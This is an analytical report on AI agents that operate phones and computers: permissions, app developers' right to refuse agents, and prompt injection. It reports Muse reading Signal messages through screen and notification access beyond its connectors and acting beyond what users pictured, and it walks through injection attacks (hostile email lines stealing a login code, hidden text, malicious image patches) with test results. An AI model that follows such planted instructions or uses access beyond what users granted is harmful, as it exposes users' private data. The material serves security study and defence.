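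In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) describes testing whether an app could read the database where Apple's Messages app stores conversations. He added test code to his own app, Micro.blog, which, like Muse, runs outside the App Store's sandbox. When the code tried to open the database, macOS blocked it because Micro.blog didn't have Full Disk Access. He then had Micro.blog try to control Terminal and use Terminal's access to read the database. macOS showed a permission prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

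Aten later wrote that he had declined to connect Messages but then found it enabled in Muse's settings. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, quotes this but finds the story confusing because Aten doesn't clearly describe the circumstances. In a post that Tsai reproduces, Mac developer Jeff Johnson says that Aten granted Full Disk Access and won't admit it, even to himself.

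Johnson may be right about the permission. According to Singleton, the setting for Messages stays greyed out unless Full Disk Access is on, so if Aten found it enabled, his Mac presumably had Full Disk Access by then. This doesn't establish who turned on the connector, or when. It is also quite possible to click through a series of setup screens, grant Full Disk Access along the way, and sincerely remember refusing. In that case, Meta would be right that the permission existed, even though Aten never agreed to have his messages read.

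### A route the denial left out

Meta's denial and Reece's test both concern the stored database, but Muse can also reach messages by reading the screen. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in November, begins with a Meta employee whose Muse had reminded her to answer her sister on Signal. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". Reuters, staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, then tried to reproduce the access.

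*An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) describes requests for Muse to read Signal messages on several systems. On an Android phone, Muse got the text from notifications. On a Mac, it used the accessibility and screenshot tools. In both cases, it bypassed its own connector system and relied on permissions from its initial setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

| Route to messages on a Mac | What it requires | What tests found |
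|---|---|---|
| The stored Messages database | Full Disk Access and, according to Meta, the Messages connector | macOS blocked Reece's app, which lacked Full Disk Access |
| Controlling another app that has Full Disk Access | The user's approval in a prompt | Reece's attempt triggered the prompt |
| Text on the screen | Permission to use the accessibility interface and record the screen | Muse read Signal messages this way in the tests Paul describes |

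The Reuters tests weaken the claim that Muse can't read conversations without Full Disk Access. If Aten had allowed Muse to see and control his Mac, it might have read an open chat or a notification banner. But the tests don't explain what happened to him. They took place about two months later and used a different messaging app, and the testers asked Muse to read the messages, whereas Aten had asked for nothing.

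It isn't established whether Aten knowingly granted Full Disk Access, how the connector came to be on, or which route the text took. A record of what Muse opened would probably show the route, but macOS doesn't give users such a record.

### The agent's own explanation

Muse's answer about notification previews is weak evidence of where the text came from. A language model writes an explanation from the text in its input and the patterns it learned in training. If the software around it doesn't include a record of where each piece of text came from, the model can't check the source but can still produce a fluent answer. Reece calls the explanation a hallucination, meaning something a model makes up. That is likely, though the answer could also have been partly right by accident, since a notification banner is also text on the screen.

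Nobody has shown that Muse had the true answer and gave a different one, so TechRadar's claim that it lied is unproven. For the same reason, a confession from Muse would have been no better evidence than its denial.

When models explain their answers, they can leave out information in the prompt that influenced those answers. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but settings, logs and repeated tests are still much stronger evidence of what an agent can access than the agent's own account.

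The information in Muse's message to Aten is better evidence than Muse's explanation of how it got that information. Aten recognised the conversation and the editor's message as real. Other strange messages from Muse are harder to interpret. One Meta employee asked about fishing weather and got balances for two bank accounts he had never discussed with Muse. A member of Meta's AI team told colleagues that built-in prompts meant to keep users engaged seemed to be causing hallucinations. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Paul reports that Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to someone else.

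### Foreseeing what the agent will do

Long before AI agents, people had trouble foreseeing what programs would do with the access they had. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar, Hosseini and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones that recorded every use of a permission for a week, then asked them about examples. Although the participants had accepted the apps' permissions, at least 80% would have blocked one or more of the uses, and overall they wanted to block over a third.

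An ordinary app does roughly what its code tells it to do, but even the developer of an agent can't list all its uses in advance. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta said at launch that users could separate reading from writing and limit a permission to one task, while a separate system called Sentinel would allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Someone who read that and left Signal unconnected would reasonably have expected Muse to stay out of Signal.

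Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer the man's home address. The buyer drove half an hour and left without the keyboard, because Muse hadn't told the seller he was coming. The seller had authorised a sale, and giving a buyer an address is a normal part of one, but he hadn't pictured it happening without him.

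Meta's main reply to the Reuters findings is that users explicitly grant every permission. A spokesperson told Ma that Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording and then confirm in the system settings, and that Android users have to opt in to notification access. But a Meta employee wrote that Muse had notification access on Android by default. Both could be true if Muse's setup leads Android users through turning on notification access as a routine step. Repeated confirmation is evidence that users meant to turn on a permission, but it is weaker evidence that they expected Muse to read Signal with it.

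Meta's terms also hold users responsible for what Muse does, according to Paul. That makes users responsible even for unforeseeable actions, though they had the least chance of predicting them.

### Refusing

Users can turn off Muse's Mac permissions and still chat with it, and Stone stressed that connecting Messages to Muse is optional. But Meta says Muse has to see and interact with a computer to work on the user's behalf, so anyone who wants it to handle an invitation in the Mac's mail program has to accept the broad permissions.

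An agent can be popular without these permissions. Muse reached the top of the American iPhone app chart even though it couldn't read other apps' messages there. A user who refuses therefore loses some functions, but not necessarily the whole product. Whether that loss is fair depends on the function. A screen reader can't work without reading the screen, but an agent that answers email could in principle work with access only to email.

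Because permissions overlap, refusing one may also have no effect. In the Reuters tests, leaving Signal unconnected didn't keep Muse out of Signal. The user would also have had to know that screen and notification access mattered, and turn both off. The other people in a conversation can't refuse at all.

### Gemini's controls on the Mac

According to AiSeek's *Gemini gains Mac computer control across apps, files and the web* (2026), which summarises Google's description, users of Google's computer use feature for the Mac choose which apps Gemini may access, approve actions, watch a live preview, and can pause or stop the work. The first release was only for paying subscribers in the United States who use it in English.

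Choosing which apps the agent can access depends less on the user's attention than any other control does. The user decides once, before the work starts, and can understand the choice without knowing about accessibility trees. As with the per-app choice in macOS 27.3, leaving out the chat app keeps the agent from reading the login code, provided that Google's software enforces the choice.

"Always allow" weakens this agreement because the setting carries over from one task to the next, as Cross explains, drawing on Google's documentation. If the user picks it for the chat app to send a friend some photos, then a month later, when the user asks Gemini to answer the invitation, Gemini still has access to the chat app and, with it, the login code. The user agreed to that access for a different task. Friedman says the feature is meant for repetitive chores, which are also the tasks for which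 people will most want to stop being asked. If the permission expired when the task ended, they would need a few more clicks.

Gemini also asks for confirmation before operations that Google's software recognises as sensitive. This helps most when the sensitive step is easy to recognise, such as a payment. In the invitation case, the harmful step could look like an ordinary reply, and the user will catch it only if the confirmation shows the complete text and they read all of it. Reading the code may not count as a sensitive operation, because the agent reads things all the time.

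The preview has a similar limit. Users will miss mistakes if they step away, but they gain little from delegating the task if they watch every step. Cross reports that Gemini keeps backups of files it works on, but they expire within 24 hours or when the user enters a new prompt. A user who notices quickly can restore a damaged spreadsheet, but can't use the backups to undo a sent message. Google also warns that code editors and developer tools carry more risk, since an agent there may run commands or change files in ways the user didn't intend.

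### When the user's own act is the grant

Apple's intent-based file access, in which picking a file also grants access to it, is one case of a more general design. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) proposed building the grant into something the user already does. One example is a special button called an access control gadget. An app can place a camera button in its window, but the operating system draws the button and handles the click. When the user presses it, the app gets a photo. The app has no access to the camera before that, and no dialog appears.

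The design needs the operating system to guarantee that the app can't disguise or cover the button, and that the press comes from the user rather than from an agent's synthetic input.

Dictation and writing tools that work on selected text come close to this idea. The user highlights the invitation, presses a key and asks for a reply, and the tool gets that passage. If the tool takes nothing beyond the selection, this process satisfies all four premises fairly well. There is no prompt to read, the user can see exactly what the tool will receive, the access ends with the request, and the user can withhold anything by not selecting it.

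Long tasks are much harder. Suppose the user wants the agent to answer twelve invitations overnight. If the user has to hand over each email, share that day's calendar, and approve the reply, that makes 36 steps, and they might as well answer the emails themselves. They also can't take the next step while asleep.

Roesner and colleagues allowed for some of this with access that lasts for a session, follows a schedule or is permanent. But a user who grants access to tomorrow's emails is again agreeing to things nobody has seen yet. The request "deal with my invitations" is also an act of the user, and it expresses a purpose better than any switch in the settings. The operating system can't turn that request into a list of permitted emails and calendar entries, however, so some other software has to interpret it.

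Two of the same authors have since worked on software that does part of this. Wu, Yang, Roesner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide what data an agent may use, then trained a model to predict their decisions. Its predictions were 85% accurate overall and 94% accurate when its confidence was high. At the overall rate, it would get about five of the 36 decisions wrong. Asking the user only about the low-confidence decisions would mean far fewer prompts, but for the rest the agent would be acting on a guess about what the user would have agreed to.

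## Whether the application should also have to agree

When a user lets an agent read and operate an application, may the company that makes the application refuse? A messaging company might not want agents reading its users' conversations, and a bank might not want them moving money. The operating system may give these companies no way to refuse. If it lets them refuse, someone has to decide whether a refusal overrides the user's consent and what happens when a company hasn't answered.

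In the invitation case, a chat app that blocked the agent would protect the login code even if the user had carelessly let the agent see the whole screen. It would also stop the agent from checking the chat for evenings when the user's friends are free, even if she wanted it to.

### Signal's argument

Signal is an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, and its vice president of strategy, Udbhav Tiwari, argued for the developer's right to refuse in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* has a transcript. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

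1. End-to-end encryption keeps a message unreadable on its way between two devices, even to Signal.
2. The receiving device has to decrypt the message to display it.
3. An agent in the operating system can read what the device displays.
4. The agent can then store the text, send it to a server or act on it, without asking the user about that step.
5. Signal can't prevent this alone, because every app depends on the operating system under it.

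They conclude that the user loses the protection encryption was supposed to give, and that operating system makers must therefore let developers keep agents out. *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Whittaker as saying that an agent's access to messages "really nullifies our reason for being".

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and Reuters' tests of Muse showed an agent reading Signal messages in this way. Whether the fourth holds depends on the agent. The conclusion is a little too strong, since encryption still keeps messages from network operators and Signal's own servers, and malware could read decrypted messages long before agents existed. But an agent differs from malware because the user installs it on purpose and a stranger can mislead it.

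A risk to messages doesn't by itself show that the developer should decide whether to allow an agent, because the user could decide instead. Whittaker answers that agents are useful because they act without asking at every step, so the user agrees to results that are very difficult to predict. She compares this to letting five men in to fix the plumbing, on condition that they keep copies of the keys and can let in anyone they like.

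Whittaker wants agents to inspect an app only if its developer has declared it compatible in a signed manifest, a file that the operating system can verify. A developer who did nothing would be treated as refusing. She also wants a log of each file an agent reads and each screen it captures, written so that people without a computer science degree can read it. Whittaker calls these measures "tourniquets" and says they don't solve the underlying problem.

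### The user's right to share

A Signal user can already forward a message, photograph the screen or read a conversation aloud to a friend. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) raises the possibility that an agent needs no further permission, because the data belongs to the device's owner, who has told the agent to act. This is a good objection to giving applications an absolute veto, since hardly anyone would want Signal to be able to stop a blind user's screen reader. It is less convincing against a cautious default, because a person who forwards a message has chosen that message and its recipient, whereas a permission given to an agent also covers future messages.

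Processing the messages on the device would keep them from the agent's maker. But a local model could still scan someone's files to build a profile for targeted advertising, as jlund (2025) points out in *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, a post on Signal's blog. Whittaker adds that the most capable models are too large to run on a personal device.

The user could limit the agent's access instead, for example by allowing Mail but not Signal in macOS 27.3. Meta described an even narrower limit in 2025, telling Fortune that the assistant in its messaging apps couldn't read messages unless users sent them to it. Whittaker accepts that confining an agent to email would reduce the harm, but says the agent would then fall far short of the general-purpose butler that companies advertise. That seems more a problem with the advertising than with the limit, since an agent confined to mail and a calendar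 can still answer the invitation.

The default matters most for users who never open the settings, and Whittaker's manifest would protect them automatically. But it would also block agents from every app whose developer has gone out of business or never heard of the manifest, even when disabled people rely on an agent to use the app.

### How applications hide their windows

Signal already has a partial way to refuse screen capture on Windows, where an application can mark its window to keep it out of screenshots. Streaming services use this copyright protection to stop people recording films. In May 2025 Signal began turning it on by default in its Windows 11 app to keep conversations out of Recall. Microsoft had excluded private browsing windows from Recall but, as jlund complains, had given other developers no dedicated setting for excluding their apps.

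The mark blocks screenshots by any program, including the user's own. Users can't share the Signal window in a video call until they turn the protection off. jlund warns that some screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly, and Tiwari names NVDA, a widely used screen reader. The mark probably interferes mainly with functions that use the screen image, such as magnification and text recognition, because screen readers get most of what they speak from interface text, which the mark doesn't remove.

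Agents that use the accessibility interface can read that text too, so the mark is a weak defence against them. Tiwari said it was "like treating a bullet wound with a bandage", partly because a Windows update or malware could undo it. The mark also protects only one end of a conversation, so the other person's computer can still capture the messages if it takes screenshots.

Signal lets users turn the protection off after a warning and a confirmation. The company sets a cautious default but lets the user decide. This gives the company less power than a veto would, and it largely answers the objection about the user's right to share.

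Android's equivalent is the secure window, which banking apps often use. A customer who takes a screenshot to save a payment confirmation or show an error to a support worker may get a black rectangle. Android's screen reader still works, and so does an agent that uses an accessibility service, unless the app also hides its text from such agents.

A secure window does not cover an app's notifications, and Muse got Signal messages from them in the Reuters test on an Android phone. An app can leave the message out of its notifications, but the user then has to open the app to read it. Secure windows also may not stop the phone maker's own software, because Android has a permission, reserved for such software, to capture protected content.

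### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant but doesn't make phones. To build Doubao into a phone's operating system, it worked with Nubia, a phone brand of the Chinese company ZTE. The first phone, the Nubia M153, went on sale on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495), and only to developers and people in the industry, according to Lv, Li and Zheng in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*. Users could ask aloud for a booking or an online order, and the assistant would move between apps to arrange it.

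On the phone, Doubao had INJECT_EVENTS, the Android permission to send synthetic input to other apps. Android reserves this permission for software that the phone's maker has signed, so ByteDance needed a partner to get it. The permission covers input only, and reading the screen takes other system privileges, although technicians cited by Lv and colleagues say that INJECT_EVENTS also lets Doubao read the screen. 极客公园's *第一款AI手机，被半个互联网“拒”了* (2026) adds that Doubao can work in the background, while an ordinary accessibility tool needs the app to be in the foreground.

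Agents on other Chinese phones have used the accessibility interface. Sacks describes a Chinese study of six phones in which agents turned on accessibility access without notifying the user. Some left it on after ordering a taxi.

Within two days of the launch, M153 users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. Two large banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told users in their apps to disable the assistant before continuing. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked it too, according to Sacks.

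WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that its existing security controls might have reacted. This is plausible, because fraud controls are designed to detect automated behaviour and an agent's taps are automated. The banks seem to have acted more deliberately, since they issued warnings asking people to turn the assistant off.

Doubao's team replied that there was no hacking and that the assistant used the permission only after the user had authorised it. They also said that the assistant would not make payments or pass identity checks for the user, and that ByteDance would not store screen content in the cloud for training. This answered the charge that the assistant acted without the user's consent, but WeChat and the banks had not consented to its use of their apps.

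The assistant sends screen content to ByteDance. An industry expert cited by Sacks said that it uploads images of the screen at each step of a task that needs planning, and that the servers process them without storing them. One user posted a video of a bank balance from the phone appearing on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. The video doesn't prove that ByteDance kept the images or trained on them, because a synchronised chat history would have the same effect. But the balance had left the phone, and the customer's bank had no say in that.

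ByteDance then withdrew some functions. On 6 December it stopped the assistant from operating financial apps, according to *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. It also limited the assistant in competitive games and in apps that reward users for activity, and removed the WeChat functions it had demonstrated.

### A formal way to refuse

Chinese rules have since moved towards requiring an agent to have the consent of both the user and the application, which lawyers there call dual authorisation. On the day the M153 went on sale, an industry standards committee published guidelines that bar agents from imitating the user to get past an app's verification. 杨 traces dual authorisation to an industry guideline from the same month, which also requires agents to identify themselves.

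In April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard what 杨 describes as China's first unfair-competition case about an AI agent. The court issued an interim order, which 杨 reads as judicial support for dual authorisation, though such an order doesn't settle the dispute. Finance has gone furthest, with an industry standard that bars agents from operating a financial app's screens without the institution's authorisation.

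ByteDance released a consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, and two days later Nubia began selling the NaviX Ultra, a new phone that includes it. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the function that operates other apps was still in beta. The function came with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), ByteDance's procedure for developers who want to accept or refuse the agent.

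A developer can refuse the assistant entirely or restrict particular pages or actions, such as screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only apps whose developers had agreed. ByteDance then began opening the remaining apps in stages, according to risk, except those whose developers had refused. A developer can still refuse later, and Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) reports that Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

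When the 30 days ended on 14 October, 155 apps had refused, according to that day's final list. 中国宁波网's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) breaks them down by company. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and its affiliates had 66. Alibaba's group had 23, the video company Kuaishou 14, the delivery company Meituan 11 and the camera maker Ezviz 7. The other 34 included banks, the three national telecom operators and two rival AI apps, DeepSeek and Kimi.

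Unlike Signal's users on Windows, the users of these apps can't overrule the refusal. They can still open WeChat by hand, but they can't tell Doubao to do it, even if they understand the risk. An app can also block the phone as well as the agent. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* had logged them out. Doubao said it had performed no operations on Tencent's game systems, and nobody has confirmed the cause.

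SAEP treats silence as refusal for 30 days and as consent afterwards. Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist quoted by 杨, approved of the initial refusal but questioned the later consent. He asked whether the notice would reach small developers, and who would compensate them for losses suffered before they discovered the problem. Sui Gang, a security researcher, saw the protocol as a repair after a crisis, not as security design. He pointed to a clause saying that the system's ability to limit particular actions depends on the software version. If that enforcement is incomplete, the developer is partly relying on ByteDance to keep its word.

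In November 2026 China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices with preinstalled agents. The ministry wants developers to declare whether they agree to agents using their apps, according to *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026). Makers must also test how the agent works with the device before they get network approval, and each agent should carry a unique identity code, according to *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (每日经济新闻, 2026). The code could help a bank tell the agent's taps from its customer's, but only if the phone passes the code to the bank's app along with the taps.

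### Security reasons and commercial reasons

*151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) suggests why different kinds of app might refuse. Messaging apps hold private conversations, banks have to confirm who is moving money, games have to keep out cheating software, and shops have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds. These concerns are reasonable, but the published list of refusals gives no reasons, so nobody outside the companies knows how much each concern mattered.

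The companies also have money at stake. Someone who orders through an agent may never see an app's opening advertisement, sponsored search results or recommendations. 钛媒体's *微信、支付宝会给豆包手机“开门”吗？* reports that Alibaba earned 343.9 billion yuan in its 2025 financial year from customer management, which covers what merchants pay for promotion and some other services. If the agent chooses the shop, merchants may decide to pay the agent's maker instead. ByteDance has a commercial interest too, since it gains whatever influence over customers the shops lose.

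At a seminar at Fudan University, two lawyers said that commercial interest was the most realistic reason for blocking other companies' agents, and that "security" was often just the public explanation. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports that most of the experts there thought a platform shouldn't demand its own authorisation for everyday tasks, because an agent is the user's tool. They made an exception for payments and other sensitive operations.

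A security argument can be right even when the motives behind it are mixed, so it is more useful to ask whether a refusal fits the risk it is meant to address. A bank that blocks agents from making transfers but lets them look up branch opening hours has fitted its restriction to the risk. A shop that bars agents from comparing prices has a much weaker case, especially if its own assistant compares them. Signal has little to lose commercially from agents because it sells no advertising, but its argument is about private conversations and doesn't apply to a shop's product pages.

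Courts and regulators elsewhere have been less willing to let platforms decide. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shops for its users. According to a lecturer at the seminar, an American appeals court later set aside a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that the users were visiting Amazon and the agent was their tool. The case continues. 宁 also reports that the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp after Meta had allowed only its own. That dispute was about assistants that people chat with inside WhatsApp, so it doesn't establish that an agent may read their other conversations.

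### Structured interfaces

An application can also cooperate with agents without opening its whole window to them, by offering a structured interface. To add the invitation's date to the calendar, the steps would be:

1. The calendar's developer declares an action called "create event", describes it in plain words, and lists what it needs, such as a title and a time.
2. The agent's software gives the model a list of the available actions.
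3. The model picks "create event" and fills in the details from the email.
4. The calendar app receives the request, checks it, and adds the event with its own code.
5. The app returns a result, such as a confirmation or an error.

The agent learns only what the action returns, without seeing the calendar's window. An action that checks whether an evening is free could return yes or no without revealing the user's other plans that week. If the chat app offers an action for sending messages but none for reading them, the login code never enters the model's input. The email and its hostile line still enter the input, because the agent has to read the email to answer it.

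Apple's version is App Intents, which Siri and the Shortcuts app use. Android 16 introduced a similar system called AppFunctions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. Microsoft has built support for it into Windows, including an on-device registry where agents can find programs that offer actions.

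In all three, a developer can refuse by not offering an action, and the app can turn down individual requests. But Apple and Google also decide which agents may make requests, which gives them the power to refuse other companies' agents. Apple lets Siri call other apps' intents directly and doesn't give rival agents the same access, though on a Mac they can run shortcuts that the user has set up. In Android 16, only privileged system software could get permission to call AppFunctions. MCP is more open because any agent that supports the protocol can use it, although Windows can still control access to what is in its registry.

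An app needs enough information about a request to assess it properly. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked whether an action could declare how risky it is, what proof an app gets that the user is present when Siri calls it, and whether there is a record the user can check afterwards. Apple's engineer suggested another forum because the session was about a different framework.

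Some Chinese platforms want more control than a list of actions gives them. According to 钛媒体, WeChat is working with phone makers on a system in which the phone's assistant passes on a request and WeChat's own agent carries it out. Alipay has a similar arrangement with the AI company StepFun, in which Alipay's agent finds a merchant and creates the order, and the user confirms the payment. This protects customers because the phone's agent never needs access to their accounts, and it also protects the platform's income because the platform keeps its influence over which merchant they get.

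The table compares these arrangements. In the first two rows the agent has permission to see the whole screen, and in the others it uses only the structured route.

| Arrangement | What the agent can see | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Screen operation without a declaration | Everything visible, including the login code | The user, and the developer only by hiding the window or blocking the agent |
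| Screen operation under SAEP | Whatever is visible in apps whose developers haven't refused | The user and the developer |
| Structured interface | The results of the actions it calls | The user, the developer, and whoever decides which agents may call |
| Request to the app's own agent | What that agent reports back | The user and the app's company, which also decides how to do the task |

Structured interfaces cover only the apps whose developers have added support for them, and 杨 expects many small apps not to do so because of the cost. Agent makers therefore keep screen operation as a fallback. Samsung's Galaxy S26 mainly uses programming interfaces that popular apps offer, according to Sacks, but Samsung is also developing a way for its agent to read the screen and tap. Doubao's consumer version also combines simulated taps with supported tools.

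An agent that can read the screen can still read messages in a chat app that offers no action for reading them. Muse had a connector system, but it read Signal through the screen instead. To protect the login code, the operating system would have to treat a missing action as a refusal of screen access as well. App Intents, AppFunctions and MCP don't require it to do so.

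## Hostile instructions in captured text and images

The sender of an invitation needs only an email address to put text in front of the model, and other people can do so too. A mail window showing one open message and twenty subject lines may contain text from twenty-one senders. A screenshot of the whole display can add text from chat contacts, advertisers, web commenters, and people who named files in a shared folder.

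According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic adds that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed, which describes almost every cross-application agent.

### The request and the content arrive together

The agent's software combines the developer's rules, the user's request and the captured content into one long input sequence for the model, usually with labels that show where each part begins. Companies train their models to give the user's words more authority than the text of an email. But the labels are part of the input too, and nothing in the model's computation prevents text labelled as an email from affecting what the agent does.

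The email also has to affect what the agent does, because the agent needs the sender's date and address to accept the invitation. If the sender writes "please reply by Friday and say whether you eat meat", the user probably wants the agent to do that. So the model can't ignore every instruction in captured content. It has to work out which ones serve the user's request, and a well-written hostile instruction will look like one of those.

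Hostile instructions may be a particular problem for tools that work on selected text. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model, released in September 2026, resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than its predecessor but does worse with text that users paste into their own messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports equal or better results than before on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, covers pasted text among the model's peculiarities.

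When a writing tool copies a highlighted email into the user's message, the effect is the same as if the user had pasted it. If the tool doesn't mark the email as someone else's words, the model may mistake a hostile instruction in it for the user's own.

### What the theft of the code requires

For the sender to get the login code, all of these conditions have to hold:

1. The agent captures his line. A tool that reads only the selection misses it if the user highlights just the date.
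2. The agent's software passes the line to the model and doesn't filter it out or drop it to save space.
3. The model follows the line as an instruction.
4. The agent can get at the code, because the chat is on the screen or because the agent has permission to open it.
5. The agent can send the code somewhere the sender can read it.
6. Neither the agent's software nor the user stops the message.
7. The code still works, and the sender has whatever else the login requires, such as the password.

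The fifth condition is unusually easy to meet here because accepting an invitation means writing to the person who sent it. The agent doesn't have to visit an unfamiliar website or contact a new address. If its software asks the user to confirm, the user sees a reply to the expected person that looks ordinary except for six extra digits.

The sender controls only the wording of his email, so he mainly influences the second and third conditions. The first and fourth depend on what the agent captures and which permissions it holds. An agent without access to the chat can't reveal the code, even if its model readily follows hostile instructions. If the agent has access to everything, a single failure can reveal the code even with a much better model. The published tests concentrate on the third condition, so their results cover only part of the risk.

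### Visible text, hidden text and altered images

The simplest hostile instruction is in plain view. It works if the user isn't reading closely, and people often use an agent so that they don't have to read everything.

Other instructions are visible to the software but not to the user, such as white text on a white background. The security company Tenable found two less obvious ways to get instructions into Google's Gemini. In one, an outsider's text was saved in a log that Gemini later summarised. In the other, a web page added a query to the user's search history, which Gemini used to personalise its answers. Hardly anyone reads their logs or old searches, and Tenable notes that these methods require almost no deception of the user.

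Screenshots exclude most but not all hidden text. In October 2025 the browser company Brave showed that AI browsers could read text in a screenshot too faint for a person to notice.

An attack can also work without any text. A vision model converts an image into numbers, and an attacker can make small changes to the pixels that shift those numbers in a chosen direction while the picture still looks normal to a person. Aichberger and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, used this to create "malicious image patches", altered areas of the screen that lead an agent to carry out the attacker's actions when it takes a screenshot. A patch could be part of a desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media. The patches worked with different user requests and screen layouts.

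The researchers attacked agents built on open models, using the models' internal workings to calculate the changes. Companies keep those details secret for Claude, GPT and Gemini, so an attacker can't do the same calculation for those models, and the study doesn't show how often a patch would work against them. It does show that filtering out suspicious sentences can't be a complete defence, because a patch contains no sentences.

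Any of these forms can make content in one application cause an action in another. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated this with an email or a calendar invitation sent to someone who uses Gemini. Gemini read the planted text only when the user asked about their emails or events. The attack could then switch on appliances in the user's home, record the user over Zoom, or find their location through the browser. The researchers told Google, and judged that the protections it added reduced the risk considerably. The mail and calendar programs correctly displayed what the sender had written, but the assistant could do things that a calendar can't.

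### The tests of 2025

Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an injected instruction achieves the attacker's goal. This rate depends heavily on how they choose the attempts, so interpreting it requires knowing how the test was designed.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of agents that operate a whole computer. The researchers connected a virtual Linux computer to copies of a discussion forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing a program by following instructions found online, with 24 attacker goals, including deleting files, stealing them and shutting down services. With two wordings of each request and two of each attack, this made 864 cases. The attacker could write only where any user of the site can, such as in a comment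 or a direct message, so the results don't depend on someone taking over a website.

In the main test, each agent started on the page with the hostile text and had three tries. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. GPT-4o, a general model adapted for computer use, carried out the attacker's goal in 66% of cases, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 43%, and OpenAI's Operator in under 8%. Operator's rate was lower largely because it stops to ask the user for approval. Its rate rose to 31% when the researchers assumed a user who approved everything.

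Agents often tried to obey but failed. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's goal in 92% of cases. Stealing a file was especially difficult because the agent had to find it, copy it and send it somewhere. Agents often tried this through the forum and the file-sharing site, but none succeeded. Between 3% and 33% of these attacks succeeded through the chat service, depending on the agent. Chat messages were also the most effective route overall. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may trust a direct message more than a public comment, and that sending data is normal in a chat program. An emailed invitation that calls for a reply has both features.

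Agents that received the accessibility tree followed fewer injected instructions, but they could do worse at the user's task. More specific requests from the user also lowered the rate at which agents followed injections, presumably because they left less of the task for the hostile text to define.

Liao and colleagues then ran 50 tasks from start to finish, with the agent navigating to the hostile text on its own. They later added newer models.

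| Agent | Successful attacks | Runs in which it never reached the text | Runs in which it recognised the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10% | 4 | 0 |
| Operator, user approves everything | 42% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 0 | 25 |

The last column counts only what the model noticed by itself. A separate safety check stopped Operator in 30 of its 50 runs.

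These rates are high partly because the researchers picked the 50 tasks on which attacks had worked best before. The comparison between models is more informative. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the agents got better at navigating and completing tasks, and the attacks succeeded more often as a result. Opus 4.6 was no less capable than Opus 4.5, but it recognised half of the injections. It fell for all the others, so its resistance depended almost entirely on recognising the attack.

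WASP, a test of web agents by Evtimov and colleagues (2025), found an even wider gap between diverting an agent and getting it to complete the attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that WASP reports separate rates for how often the text diverts an agent at any point and how often the agent completes the attack. The first ranged from 16% to 86% and the second from 0% to 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence". *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites the 16% to 86% range as WASP's attack success rate, which makes the attacks look far more successful than they were.

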